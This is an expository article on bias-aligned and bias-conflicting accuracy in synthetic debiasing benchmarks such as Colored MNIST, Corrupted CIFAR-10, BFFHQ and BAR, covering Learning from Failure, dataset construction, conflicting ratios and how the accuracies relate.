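# Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy on synthetic debiasing benchmarks

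## What a planted bias is and why accuracy is split in two

In machine learning, debiasing means keeping a model from relying on a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. To test a debiasing method, researchers often plant such a pattern in a dataset that was free of it. They train a model on the altered data, then measure its accuracy separately on test examples that follow the planted pattern (bias-aligned accuracy) and on those that break it (bias-conflicting accuracy).

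The usual example uses MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Suppose someone colours the images so that 99% of the 7s are red, 99% of the 2s are green, and so on through ten digits and ten colours. A neural network can then classify the images by the shape of the strokes or by colour alone, and both rules give the same answer on 99% of the images. If the test images are coloured the same way, you cannot tell from a score of 99% which rule the network uses.

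In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) ran a similar experiment. They drew the colour of each digit from a range belonging to its class, trained a small convolutional network on these images, and tested it on both coloured images and the original grey ones. The less the colour ranges overlapped, the worse the network did on grey digits, and at the strongest settings its accuracy fell close to 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. Its accuracy on the coloured test images stayed "deceptively" high. More data would not have helped, because the same procedure would have coloured the new images in the same way.

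Grey digits are a slightly unfair test, though, because the network had trained only on coloured ones, and some of the drop may come from that alone. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, keeping the colours but removing their link to the digits. When 99.9% of the training images had the background colour matched to their digit, a plain network scored 100% on test images with the same scheme and 10.4% on those with colours assigned at random.

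That 10.4% could come from a network that has learned nothing or from one that has learned only the colour scheme. A network that has learned nothing scores 10% on ten digits. A network that relies only on colour also scores 10%, because one image in ten has the colour that goes with its digit, and the network gets those right and the rest wrong. Separate scores for aligned and conflicting images distinguish these networks. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that a classifier without any debiasing got 99.96% of the aligned images in a coloured MNIST right and 0.56% of the conflicting ones. The mean of the two, 50.26%, could also come from a mediocre digit reader that ignores colour.

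### Target, bias attribute and shortcut

The formal definitions come from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. They treat an input as a set of attributes $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, which for a coloured digit would include its shape class and its colour. The attribute that the model is meant to predict is the target attribute, $y = a_t$. A dataset is biased when it meets two conditions. Some other attribute $a_b$ must go so closely with the target that

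$$H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0,$$

and there must be a decision rule $g_b$, outside the set of rules that the designers intended, that works by reading $a_b$. Nam and colleagues call $a_b$ the bias attribute. The rule $g_b$ is the shortcut.

$H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the target that remains once the bias attribute is known. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty before seeing the colour is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. If 99% of each digit's images have the digit's own colour and the other 1% are spread evenly over the nine remaining colours, knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty to about 0.11 bits. In practice, "approximately zero" means that the colour identifies the digit in all but a few images.

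An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if the shortcut misclassifies it. Under the rule "red means 7, green means 2", a red 7 is aligned, while a green 7 and a red 2 are both conflicting. Examples with the same target value and bias value form a group, or cell. Ten digits and ten colours give 100 groups, of which 10 are aligned and 90 conflicting. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with attribute labels, has only four groups when the target is blond hair and the bias attribute is gender.

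Here, whether an attribute counts as a bias depends on the task. Bahng and colleagues require that changing the bias leave the correct label unchanged, just as a frog is still a frog when moved from a swamp to a desert. If the task on the same images were to name the colour of the ink, the digit would be the bias attribute.

Newer papers sometimes define "aligned" and "conflicting" by the pair of label and bias value instead of by the rule. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) counts a sample as aligned when this pair follows the spurious correlation in the training data. When each class has its own colour, both definitions sort the examples identically, but the pair version makes it easier to see that two images of different classes with the same colour cannot both be aligned. If there are only two classes, one of the images must be aligned and the other conflicting,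 but with ten classes both can be conflicting, as a green 7 and a green 3 are when green is the colour of the 2s. The paper calls an aligned and a conflicting image "bias-sharing" if they have the same bias value but different classes, and claims that a classifier is most likely to confuse such pairs. It also allows a dataset to have several bias attributes, so an image can be aligned in colour but conflicting in, say, background.

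Why does a network take the shortcut at all? Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training, adjusts the network to make the average loss over the $N$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$ and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. Every example has equal weight. With 60,000 training images and 1% of them conflicting, a rule that uses only colour is wrong on 600 images, which barely affects the average loss. The network can also reduce the loss on those 600 by memorising them, without learning what a 7 looks like in general. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning Not to Learn* that many decision rules fit such training data equally well. The colour rule is the likely outcome because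 colour is a simple feature to extract.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The word "planted" also comes from Kim and colleagues. Most benchmarks of the time had the same distribution in their training and test sets, which made them unsuitable for studying bias, so the group took well-balanced public datasets and planted biases in the training sets only. They gave each MNIST digit its own mean colour in training and a random one in testing. For photographs, they used bright dogs and dark cats in one training set and dark dogs and bright cats in another. They also built a set of celebrity faces in which the women were under 30 and the men 40 or over.

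Li and Vasconcelos followed in 2019 with the colour ranges described above, and Bahng and colleagues with a version called Biased MNIST, where the colour is in the background. None of the three papers described examples as aligned or conflicting. Bahng and colleagues reported "biased" accuracy, on test data with the same colour scheme as the training data, and "unbiased" accuracy, on data with colours assigned independently of the digits. They also came very close to the later split with a ten-by-ten grid showing the accuracy for each combination of colour and digit. The plain network did well on the diagonal, where colour and digit match, and poorly off it. In papers from that period, "biased accuracy" is roughly the later aligned accuracy, while "unbiased accuracy" is an average over the whole grid, including the diagonal.

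Nam and colleagues introduced the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" in 2020, along with a test set containing only the off-diagonal cells. They applied the same scheme to Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object in which each kind mostly appears with its own type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation.

### Learning from Failure

The same paper's method, Learning from Failure (LfF), has become a standard point of comparison on these benchmarks. It needs no labels for the bias attribute, such as which images are red. It is based on two experiments.

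In one experiment, Nam and colleagues trained a network on coloured MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, using first the digit and then the colour as the target, with the other attribute as the bias. When the target was the digit, accuracy on an unbiased test set was 50.34%, compared with 96.41% after training on unbiased data. When the target was the colour, the two figures were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. They interpret this to mean that a bias does harm only when it is easier for the network to learn than the target. They call a harmful bias "malignant" and a harmless one "benign".

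The other experiment tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples. When colour was the bias, the loss on aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and fell only after the aligned loss had almost vanished. This is what one would expect if the network learns the colour rule early and becomes confidently wrong about every green 7. A high loss early in training is therefore a usable sign that an example is conflicting. When the roles were swapped, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

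LfF uses that sign by training two networks together on the same batches of images. One network, $f_B$, is meant to become as biased as possible, and the other, $f_D$, is the one people will use.

The biased network trains with a loss called generalised cross-entropy (GCE). If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy (CE) is $-\log p_y$, and

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

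As $q$ approaches zero, GCE becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient, which determines how far each example pushes the network's weights, equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. Nam and colleagues set $q = 0.7$, so an example whose correct label the network already gives probability 0.95 keeps about 96% of its cross-entropy gradient, while an example at 0.05 keeps about 12%. Training therefore reinforces whatever the network learns easily early on, and images that contradict it have little effect. In the coloured MNIST experiments, $f_B$ reached 100% accuracy on aligned images and close to chance on conflicting ones.

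The debiased network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example $x$ has a weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

If $f_B$ has a loss of 0.05 on a red 7 and $f_D$ has a loss of 0.45, the weight is 0.1, and the image has little influence on $f_D$. On a green 7, $f_B$ might have a loss of 4 and $f_D$ a loss of 1, which gives a weight of 0.8. If the two losses are equal, the weight is 0.5. In practice, the method uses a running average of each loss instead of the latest value, which keeps the weights from fluctuating sharply.

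The exaggerated bias of $f_B$ is essential. When Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the unbiased accuracy of $f_D$ with 99% aligned training images fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than with no debiasing (50.34%). A network trained with the ordinary loss partly learns the digits, so it classifies many bias-conflicting images correctly, and the weights no longer distinguish them from the aligned images.

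In the NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from Failure* (LfF, 2020), one referee objected to the claim that the method needs no human knowledge about the bias. Someone has to know that the quickly learned attribute is the unwanted one, and in a colour-naming task it would not be. The referee accepted the approach once the authors agreed to say this explicitly, and the published version describes the required knowledge as a yes-or-no judgement about whether the bias in the data behaves in this way. Another referee doubted that "malignant" and "benign" are stable properties of a bias, since changing the architecture, the learning rate or the amount of data might turn one into the other. This objection is fair, because LfF depends on an ordering of difficulty that the experiments show only for particular networks on particular data.

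LfF also depends on having conflicting examples to upweight. *BiasEdit* tested it on a coloured MNIST with no conflicting images in the training set, and its conflicting accuracy was 1.13%. Debiasing can also lower accuracy on aligned images, which conflicting accuracy alone doesn't show. A referee noticed that on Corrupted CIFAR-10 the debiased network got only about 60% of the aligned images right.

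### Swapping features between images

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, thought that reweighting a handful of conflicting images would have limited benefit because a network can memorise them. In a preliminary test on coloured MNIST, they compared batches containing 50% conflicting images, drawn from a small pool, to batches containing only 1%, drawn from a pool five times as large. The larger pool gave 77.97% accuracy on an unbiased test set, against 67.19% for the smaller one, although the first figure varied a good deal between runs.

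Their method, DFA (some later papers call it DisEnt), creates the missing variety. One encoder learns the features that define the class, which they call intrinsic, and another learns the bias features. DFA uses the GCE loss and the weight $W$ from LfF to separate them. It then shuffles the bias features among the images in a batch, so that the shape of a red 7 is combined with the colour of a green 2 to make a new conflicting example. The shuffling starts only after 10,000 training steps, because features that are not yet separated act as noise. The same paper introduced BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the target is age, the bias attribute is gender, and nearly all the women are young and nearly all the men are old.

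### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these datasets, in part for problems that the 2020 papers did not consider. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, look for a less biased subnetwork inside an ordinarily trained network by switching off some of its units without changing the remaining weights. They test this on datasets including colour-biased MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses coloured MNIST to check a technique for locating biases inside a network. Coloured MNIST is useful here because, unlike with web photographs, the experimenter can recolour any image and so knows which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to colour.

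Other papers also use a deliberately biased helper network. *EMO-Debias* (2025) adapts LfF to recognising emotions in speech, where a recording can carry several emotions and the bias attribute is the speaker's gender. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains a classifier on the biased data, then searches the images about which it is most confident for visual concepts that are probably spurious.

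In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) apply the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" to generated images. They train diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on Biased MNIST, BFFHQ and a two-colour variant of MNIST, then count how many generated images are aligned. They write $\rho$ for the aligned share, as Bahng and colleagues in effect did in 2019. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, $\rho$ is the conflicting share, so a low value means a heavily biased dataset.

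## Building the training set and setting the conflicting ratio

Most of these datasets come from one recipe. You take a dataset with $K$ classes, choose a bias attribute with $K$ possible values, and pair each class with a value of its own. Then you go through the training images one by one. With probability $p_{\text{align}}$, an image gets the value that belongs to its class. Otherwise it gets one of the other $K-1$ values, each with the same probability. Nam and colleagues express the rule as a conditional distribution, which in slightly simplified notation is

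$$p_{\text{train}}(a_b \mid a_t) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{align}} & \text{if } a_b = g(a_t), \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 - p_{\text{align}}}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$a_t$ is the target, $a_b$ is the bias attribute, and $g$ is the pairing between them. With ten digits and $p_{\text{align}} = 0.99$, a 7 is red with probability 0.99 and each of the nine other colours with probability 0.0011. The conflicting ratio is $1 - p_{\text{align}}$, written as a percentage.

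The pairing has to be one-to-one so that a network can use the shortcut alone to predict every class. If there were five colours for ten digits, two digits would share each colour, and a network that used only colour could classify at most about half the images correctly. Ordinary training would then lead it to use shape as well, which the benchmark is designed to avoid.

The rule sets the colour for a given class but does not change the class sizes. Unequal class sizes can cause errors of their own, so Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave each class the same number of images in their version of Waterbirds, described in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*. In this version, water birds mostly appear in wet habitats and land birds in dry ones.

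A script can apply the rule by tossing a weighted coin for each image or by fixing the number of conflicting images in advance. With the coin, the number varies each time the dataset is built. For 60,000 images and a 1% ratio, it averages 600 with a standard deviation of about 24. Fixing the number removes this variation and has no drawback.

A script can give any digit image any colour, but changing the age or gender of a person in a photograph is harder, so the makers of face datasets create the correlation by choosing which photographs to include. The supply of conflicting photographs then limits the conflicting ratio, and those photographs may differ from the aligned ones in more than the bias attribute.

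### Colored MNIST and Biased MNIST

For Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues drew ten RGB colours at random and used the same ten in all their experiments. Each colour is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, so the three channels vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. An aligned 7 gets a colour sampled from 7's distribution, and a conflicting 7 gets one sampled from another digit's distribution.

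They tried $\sigma$ values of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Lower values add less noise, which makes the colour a more consistent cue. If each channel runs from 0 to 1, a $\sigma$ of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file, and 0.005 is about one step, too small to see. Their main results use the fourth noise level, which is 0.005 if the levels are numbered in the order listed.

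When the ten colours are chosen at random, roughly one set in six contains two colours within 0.1 of each other on the 0–1 scale, close enough for noise of 0.05 to blur them. Two groups that follow the same written recipe can therefore end up with datasets of different difficulty, unless they use the same published colours.

Biased MNIST avoids this by using fixed colours, which Roos and colleagues list with their RGB values, from pure red (255, 0, 0) for the digit 0 to mid-grey (128, 128, 128) for 9. It colours the background, which covers most of the image, whereas Nam and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, colour the strokes of the digit.

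Scores on Biased MNIST and Colored MNIST cannot be compared directly. When 99% of the training images were bias-aligned, ordinary training reached 88.9% accuracy on an unbiased test set for Biased MNIST (De Moura Matos and colleagues) and 50.34% for Colored MNIST (Nam and colleagues). The placement of the colour is probably not the only cause of this gap, because the Biased MNIST experiment used a convolutional network and the Colored MNIST experiment used a small fully connected one.

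Multi-Color MNIST has two biases, the colours of the left and right halves of the background, each with its own share of bias-aligned images. Zhao and colleagues used a version in which 99% of images were aligned for the left colour and 95% for the right. If the two colours are assigned independently, only 0.05% of the images conflict with both biases, or about 30 in 60,000.

The work on invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features whose link to the label holds across several environments, uses an unrelated dataset that is also called Colored MNIST. It has only two classes, and some of its images are deliberately mislabelled, so even a model that reads every digit correctly cannot score 100%. Its figures are not comparable with those for the ten-class version.

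### Three versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes: planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers pair these classes with corruptions from a collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to test image classifiers on degraded images. Each corruption has several levels of severity.

At least three datasets are called Corrupted CIFAR-10. Nam and colleagues built two, which they distinguish with a superscript, and Lee and colleagues built another.

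| Version | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, Nam and colleagues | snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation, saturation |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10², Nam and colleagues | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, speckle noise, Gaussian blur, defocus blur, glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur, no corruption |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, frost, elastic distortion, Gaussian blur, defocus blur, impulse noise, saturation, pixelation |

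Six of the corruptions in Lee and colleagues' list also appear in Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, and the other four appear in Corrupted CIFAR-10². Lee and colleagues paired the corruptions with the classes in the order listed, so most planes are too bright and most trucks are pixelated.

The network could tell apart the corruptions in Corrupted CIFAR-10², even though four are kinds of noise and five are kinds of blur, which people could easily mix up. When Nam and colleagues made the corruption the target, accuracy on unbiased test images was 98.64% for this version and 98.34% for Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, so the similarity between corruptions does not seem to make it a weaker test.

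The choice of version affects debiasing results. Lee and colleagues ran LfF on all three with a conflicting ratio of 5%, and it scored 50.27% on their own version, 58.99% on Corrupted CIFAR-10¹ and 58.77% on Corrupted CIFAR-10². In the same paper, DFA's advantage over LfF at that ratio was only about one percentage point, far less than the gap of more than eight points between their version and the other two. A paper that reuses baseline figures from another therefore needs the same list of corruptions. In De Moura Matos and colleagues' results table for Corrupted CIFAR-10, for example, the figures for four earlier methods are identical to those that Lee and colleagues published.

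Severity is another setting. Lee and colleagues used the highest of five levels, while Nam and colleagues used level 4 on a scale of 1 to 4 for their main results. These two settings may not be the same.

### BFFHQ and BAR

Lee and colleagues selected the photographs in BFFHQ, a set of faces that links age to gender, from the larger Flickr-Faces-HQ collection. "Young" means aged 10 to 29 and "old" means 40 to 59, so people in their thirties are absent. Of the 19,200 training photographs, 19,104 are aligned (young women and old men) and 96, exactly 0.5%, are conflicting (young men and old women).

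The conflicting ratio can be unclear even for a dataset with published counts. Roos and colleagues describe BFFHQ as 95% aligned in their text but give 0.995 in a figure caption. With 19,200 photographs, the first figure implies 960 conflicting examples and the second implies 96. Both are plausible, because others have since used BFFHQ with more conflicting images. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, for example, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained on it with conflicting ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%.

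BAR (Biased Action Recognition) is the only one of these benchmarks whose bias was not added artificially. Nam and colleagues collected photographs of six actions, each with a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving under water, fishing on a water surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. They took the photographs from two existing research datasets and Google Image Search. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked whether each photograph clearly showed the action and whether the typical place was visible, and drew a box around the place. For fishing, the water had to fill more than 90% of the background.

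The training set contains the 1,941 photographs that show the typical place, from 163 of fishing to 520 of diving, and the evaluation set contains the 654 that don't. The original conflicting ratio is therefore zero, apart from any mistakes the workers made.

Later versions of BAR add some conflicting images to the training set. Wang and colleagues used ratios of 1% and 5%. If the training set stays near its original size, 1% is about 19 images across all six actions. The formula at the start of this section doesn't describe these images well, because an unusual place for climbing, such as an indoor wall, need not be one of the five places that belong to the other actions. You can therefore count the conflicting images but not sort them into a grid of actions and places.

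### When the nominal ratio is not the real one

Lee and colleagues made their Colored MNIST at nominal conflicting ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%. They give the number of aligned and conflicting images for each, so the actual ratios can be calculated. In the table, "per group" is the average number of images for each of the 90 conflicting combinations of class and bias value.

| Nominal ratio | Colored MNIST: conflicting images | Real ratio | Per group | Corrupted CIFAR-10: conflicting images | Real ratio | Per group |
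|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 249 of 55,000 | 0.45% | 2.8 | 228 of 45,060 | 0.51% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 491 of 55,000 | 0.89% | 5.5 | 442 of 44,969 | 0.98% | 4.9 |
| 2% | 986 of 55,000 | 1.79% | 11.0 | 887 of 45,032 | 1.97% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 2,449 of 55,000 | 4.45% | 27.2 | 2,242 of 45,062 | 4.98% | 24.9 |

The Corrupted CIFAR-10 counts are within 14 images of the nominal values, but the Colored MNIST counts are all about a tenth too low. Chance cannot explain this shortfall. At 5%, independent draws would give an average of 2,750 conflicting images with a standard deviation of about 51, and the dataset has 301 fewer than that average.

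Lee and colleagues do not explain the shortfall, but a small slip in the sampling would produce it. Suppose the script picks 5% of the images for a random colour and draws that colour from all ten instead of from the other nine. One time in ten, the draw returns the digit's own colour, and the image ends up aligned after all. In general, if a share $q$ of the images gets a random value out of all $K$, the real conflicting ratio is

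$$c = q \cdot \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For ten colours this is $0.9q$, which predicts about 248, 495, 990 and 2,475 conflicting images. The actual counts are close, at 249, 491, 986 and 2,449. This is only an arithmetic match, and confirming the formula would require the script that made the images.

This mistake is easy to make because the usual wording allows it. Roos and colleagues say in their main text that the non-matching images in Biased MNIST have randomly assigned colours, but in their appendix they specify a colour that belongs to a different class. Only the appendix version gives the intended ratio. The error is larger with fewer classes, and with two, drawing from both values would halve the conflicting ratio.

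A difference of a tenth in the number of conflicting images probably matters little for ordinary training. Nam and colleagues trained on 60,000 images, so their 0.5% setting should contain about 300 conflicting images, a fifth more than the 249 of Lee and colleagues, but the unbiased accuracies were almost the same, 35.34% and 35.19%. This comparison is rough because the learning rate and other settings also differed between the two experiments.

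The ratio matters more when a method uses it as an input. De Moura Matos and colleagues weight each training example so that all groups contribute equally to the loss. With $\rho$ as the aligned share, the weights are

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{K\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{K-1}{K(1-\rho)}.$$

At $K = 10$ and $\rho = 0.995$, an aligned image has a weight of about 0.1 and a conflicting image a weight of 180. The conflicting images should carry 90% of the total weight, because 90 of the 100 groups are conflicting. If the real ratio is 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the correct weight is about 199, so a weight of 180 gives the conflicting images roughly a tenth less influence than intended. This error does not affect De Moura Matos and colleagues' results, because they did not use Lee and colleagues' Colored MNIST, but it would affect anyone who ran their method on that dataset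 with the nominal ratio.

### How many images each group gets

At the 0.5% setting, Colored MNIST has on average fewer than three images for each conflicting combination of digit and colour, against about 5,500 for each aligned one. If the conflicting images are spread across the 90 conflicting groups at random, about six groups are expected to be empty, so the training set may contain no purple 4s, for example. The expected number for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is about seven. Any method that estimates something separately for each group, such as its average loss, therefore has very few images to use for the conflicting groups.

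Lee and colleagues trained with 256 images per batch. If 0.45% of the training images are conflicting, a batch contains 1.2 conflicting images on average, and nearly a third of batches contain none. Zhao and colleagues designed a method that balances the influence of aligned and conflicting images within each batch. They concluded that expecting conflicting images from every class in a batch was unrealistic, so they used one balancing factor for all classes.

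The same percentage can mean very different things in datasets with different numbers of classes. For $N$ training images of equally common classes and a conflicting ratio $c$, each conflicting group has on average

$$\frac{cN}{K(K-1)}$$

images. BFFHQ has two classes and so only two conflicting groups. Its 96 conflicting photographs come to 48 per group, if they divide evenly, which is 17 times as many as in Colored MNIST at the same nominal ratio, from a training set about a third of the size. A result at "0.5%" on BFFHQ says little about how a method would cope with 0.5% on ten classes.

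Lee and colleagues' batch experiment suggested that showing the network the same few images more often doesn't solve the problem, so the number of images in each group is often more informative than the conflicting ratio.

### Why the ratios run from 0.5 to 5%

The usual grid of ratios comes from Nam and colleagues, who in 2020 trained on 95, 98, 99 and 99.5% aligned images. Lee and colleagues used the same settings a year later but labelled them by the conflicting share, as 5, 2, 1 and 0.5%. Both papers head the column "Ratio (%)", so only the numbers show which ratio is meant. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues kept the grid for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. De Moura Matos and colleagues still used it for Corrupted CIFAR-10 in 2026, but tested Biased MNIST at 99, 99.5 and 99.7% aligned.

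Papers reuse the same four ratios partly for convenience, since many copy baseline figures from earlier papers and can do so only at ratios those papers tested. The range is also sensible for ten classes. Each step down cuts the number of conflicting images by half or a little more, and across the four settings ordinary training on Colored MNIST goes from moderately to severely biased, with unbiased accuracy falling from 77.63% at a 5% ratio to 35.34% at 0.5%.

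Results outside this range are less informative. With many more conflicting images, ordinary training does well enough that debiasing methods have little room to improve on it. If there are far fewer, some groups have no images. The 99.9% aligned setting that Bahng and colleagues used in 2019 leaves about 60 conflicting images for 90 groups, and their plain network scored at chance on test images with random colours. A debiasing method might fail in that setting because it has too little data.

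For a new dataset, it makes more sense to decide how many images each conflicting group should have and then work out the ratio than to start from the 0.5 to 5% range. A dataset with a hundred classes has 9,900 conflicting groups, and even at 5% a training set of 50,000 images would have only 2,500 conflicting images to spread over them.

### What to record

A dataset name and a ratio are not enough to rebuild one of these training sets. The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts, with one row for each class and one column for each bias value. The table gives the real ratio, shows which groups are empty, and would have immediately revealed the shortfall in Colored MNIST. The counts should exclude any images held out for validation, because the split can change how many conflicting images remain. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained on 55,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training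 images.

The random seed for building the dataset needs to be recorded separately from the seed for training the network. Papers typically average over three runs. If all three use the same dataset, the reported spread reflects only the randomness of training. If each run uses a new dataset, the spread also includes variation in which images became conflicting. That variation could matter when each group has fewer than three images, and a reader cannot tell from the mean and standard deviation whether it is included.

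For coloured digits, the record should give the RGB value for each class, whether the colour is on the digit or the background, the noise $\sigma$, and the scale of the colour channels. It should also state whether conflicting images can have any of the colours or only those of other classes. For corrupted photographs, it should list the corruptions, the class paired with each, and the severity level on a named scale. For datasets made by selecting existing images, such as BFFHQ, it should include the selection criteria and, ideally, a list of the files.

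Short labels for settings are a poor substitute for stating the values. For example, the instructions for Nam and colleagues' released code include a sample training command with the settings "skewed3 severity4". Someone with the code can look up what these mean, but readers can't tell the conflicting ratio or the amount of colour noise from the labels alone.

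## Building the test set and computing the accuracies

To measure how much a network relies on colour, you need test images whose colour gives no information about the digit. Nam and colleagues use the same number of images for every combination of target value (digit) and bias value (colour). With ten digits and ten colours, this makes 100 equal groups, which they call the unbiased evaluation set. They leave out the ten groups whose colour matches the digit to get the bias-conflicting evaluation set.

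For coloured digits, the easy way is to give each of MNIST's 10,000 test images a colour drawn at random from all ten. Drawing from all ten would make a training set's bias differ from its stated level, but it is correct here because one test image in ten should be aligned. Each combination of digit and colour then has about 100 images. The groups are not exactly equal, partly because MNIST has 1,135 test images of the digit 1 and only 892 of the digit 5. Exactly equal groups could have at most 89 images each.

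Another option is to colour each test digit in all ten colours, which makes 100,000 images. The red 7s and the green 7s then have identical handwriting, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the colour. The extra images contain no new handwriting, though, so they don't provide ten times as much evidence. In either case, the test colours need the same mean values and noise as the training colours. Otherwise, the colours themselves change as well as their pairing with the digits.

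For CelebA's photographs, whose groups differ greatly in size, Nam and colleagues compute the accuracy within each group and then average over the groups:

$$U = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{b} \mathrm{acc}(y, b).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(y,b)$ is the accuracy on the group of images with target value $y$ and bias value $b$. Every group counts equally, regardless of size. Plain accuracy over all images would mostly reflect the largest groups.

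BAR, the action dataset, has no such grid. Its evaluation set contains only bias-conflicting photographs, with between 42 (fishing) and 159 (diving) per action. The average over photographs can therefore differ from the average over actions, and a paper should state which one it reports.

### How the three accuracies are related

Let $A$ be the aligned accuracy, $C$ the conflicting accuracy and $U$ the unbiased accuracy, and let each group have $n$ test images. There are $K$ aligned groups and $K(K-1)$ conflicting ones. The network gets $KnA$ aligned images and $K(K-1)nC$ conflicting images right, out of $K^2n$ in total, so

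$$U = \frac{KnA + K(K-1)nC}{K^2 n} = \frac{1}{K}\,A + \frac{K-1}{K}\,C.$$

With ten classes, the aligned images have a weight of 10% in the unbiased accuracy and the conflicting images 90%. With two classes, each group has 50%. The unbiased accuracy is therefore close to the conflicting accuracy with ten classes, and halfway between the aligned and conflicting accuracies with two.

The formula also gives the scores to expect from models that have learned nothing useful. Each table entry lists aligned, conflicting and unbiased accuracy, in that order.

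| What the model does | Ten classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the bias attribute | 100 / 0 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 50 |
| Guesses, or always gives the same answer | 10 / 10 / 10 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Reads the bias attribute and avoids the class that goes with it | 0 / 11.1 / 10 | 0 / 100 / 50 |
| Reads the target perfectly | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

A model that ignores the target gets an unbiased accuracy of $1/K$ however it uses the colour, because the colour is independent of the digit on this test set. Its conflicting accuracy can be slightly higher. If a conflicting image is red, the digit is one of the nine other than 7, so a model that uses only the colour can be right at most one time in nine.

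A conflicting accuracy clearly below 10% on ten classes is a sign that the network actively uses the cue. Random guessing would score 10%, give or take about 0.3 points on 9,000 test images, so a score of 4% or 5% means that something is pushing answers away from the correct class. Nam and colleagues tested HEX, a method meant to remove texture information from a network's features, on the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99.5% aligned training images. It scored 4.22% on conflicting images, so the network was still following the corruption.

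A network can score well above 10% on conflicting images and still depend heavily on colour. The gap $A - C$ shows this dependence better than conflicting accuracy alone. Suppose a network follows the colour on a share $s$ of all images and reads the digit correctly with probability $d$ on the rest. Its aligned accuracy is $s + (1-s)d$ and its conflicting accuracy is $(1-s)d$, so the gap is $s$. Real networks do not divide images so neatly, but the gap still roughly measures the share of answers that colour decides. A negative gap means that the matching colour makes the right answer less likely.

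### Recovering an aligned accuracy that a paper leaves out

Many papers give the unbiased accuracy and sometimes the conflicting accuracy, but not the aligned one. If both of the others are available, rearranging the formula gives it:

$$A = K\,U - (K-1)\,C.$$

For example, Nam and colleagues reported in 2020 that ordinary training on Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned training images scored 35.34% on the unbiased set and 28.15% on the conflicting set. The aligned accuracy must then be $10 \times 35.34 - 9 \times 28.15 = 100.05$, or 100% allowing for rounding. LfF scored 63.39% and 63.49% on the same sets, which gives an aligned accuracy of $633.9 - 571.41 = 62.49$. So LfF more than doubled the conflicting accuracy but lowered the aligned accuracy from about 100% to about 62%.

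The same calculation for the other methods in that experiment shows how much their accuracy on the aligned images differs. Group DRO and REPAIR use the colour labels during training, but LfF does not. Group DRO puts the most weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Method | Unbiased | Conflicting | Implied aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.34 | 28.15 | 100.1 |
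| HEX | 41.38 | 35.05 | 98.4 |
| REPAIR | 56.40 | 57.27 | 48.6 |
| Group DRO | 59.67 | 57.07 | 83.1 |
| LfF | 63.39 | 63.49 | 62.5 |

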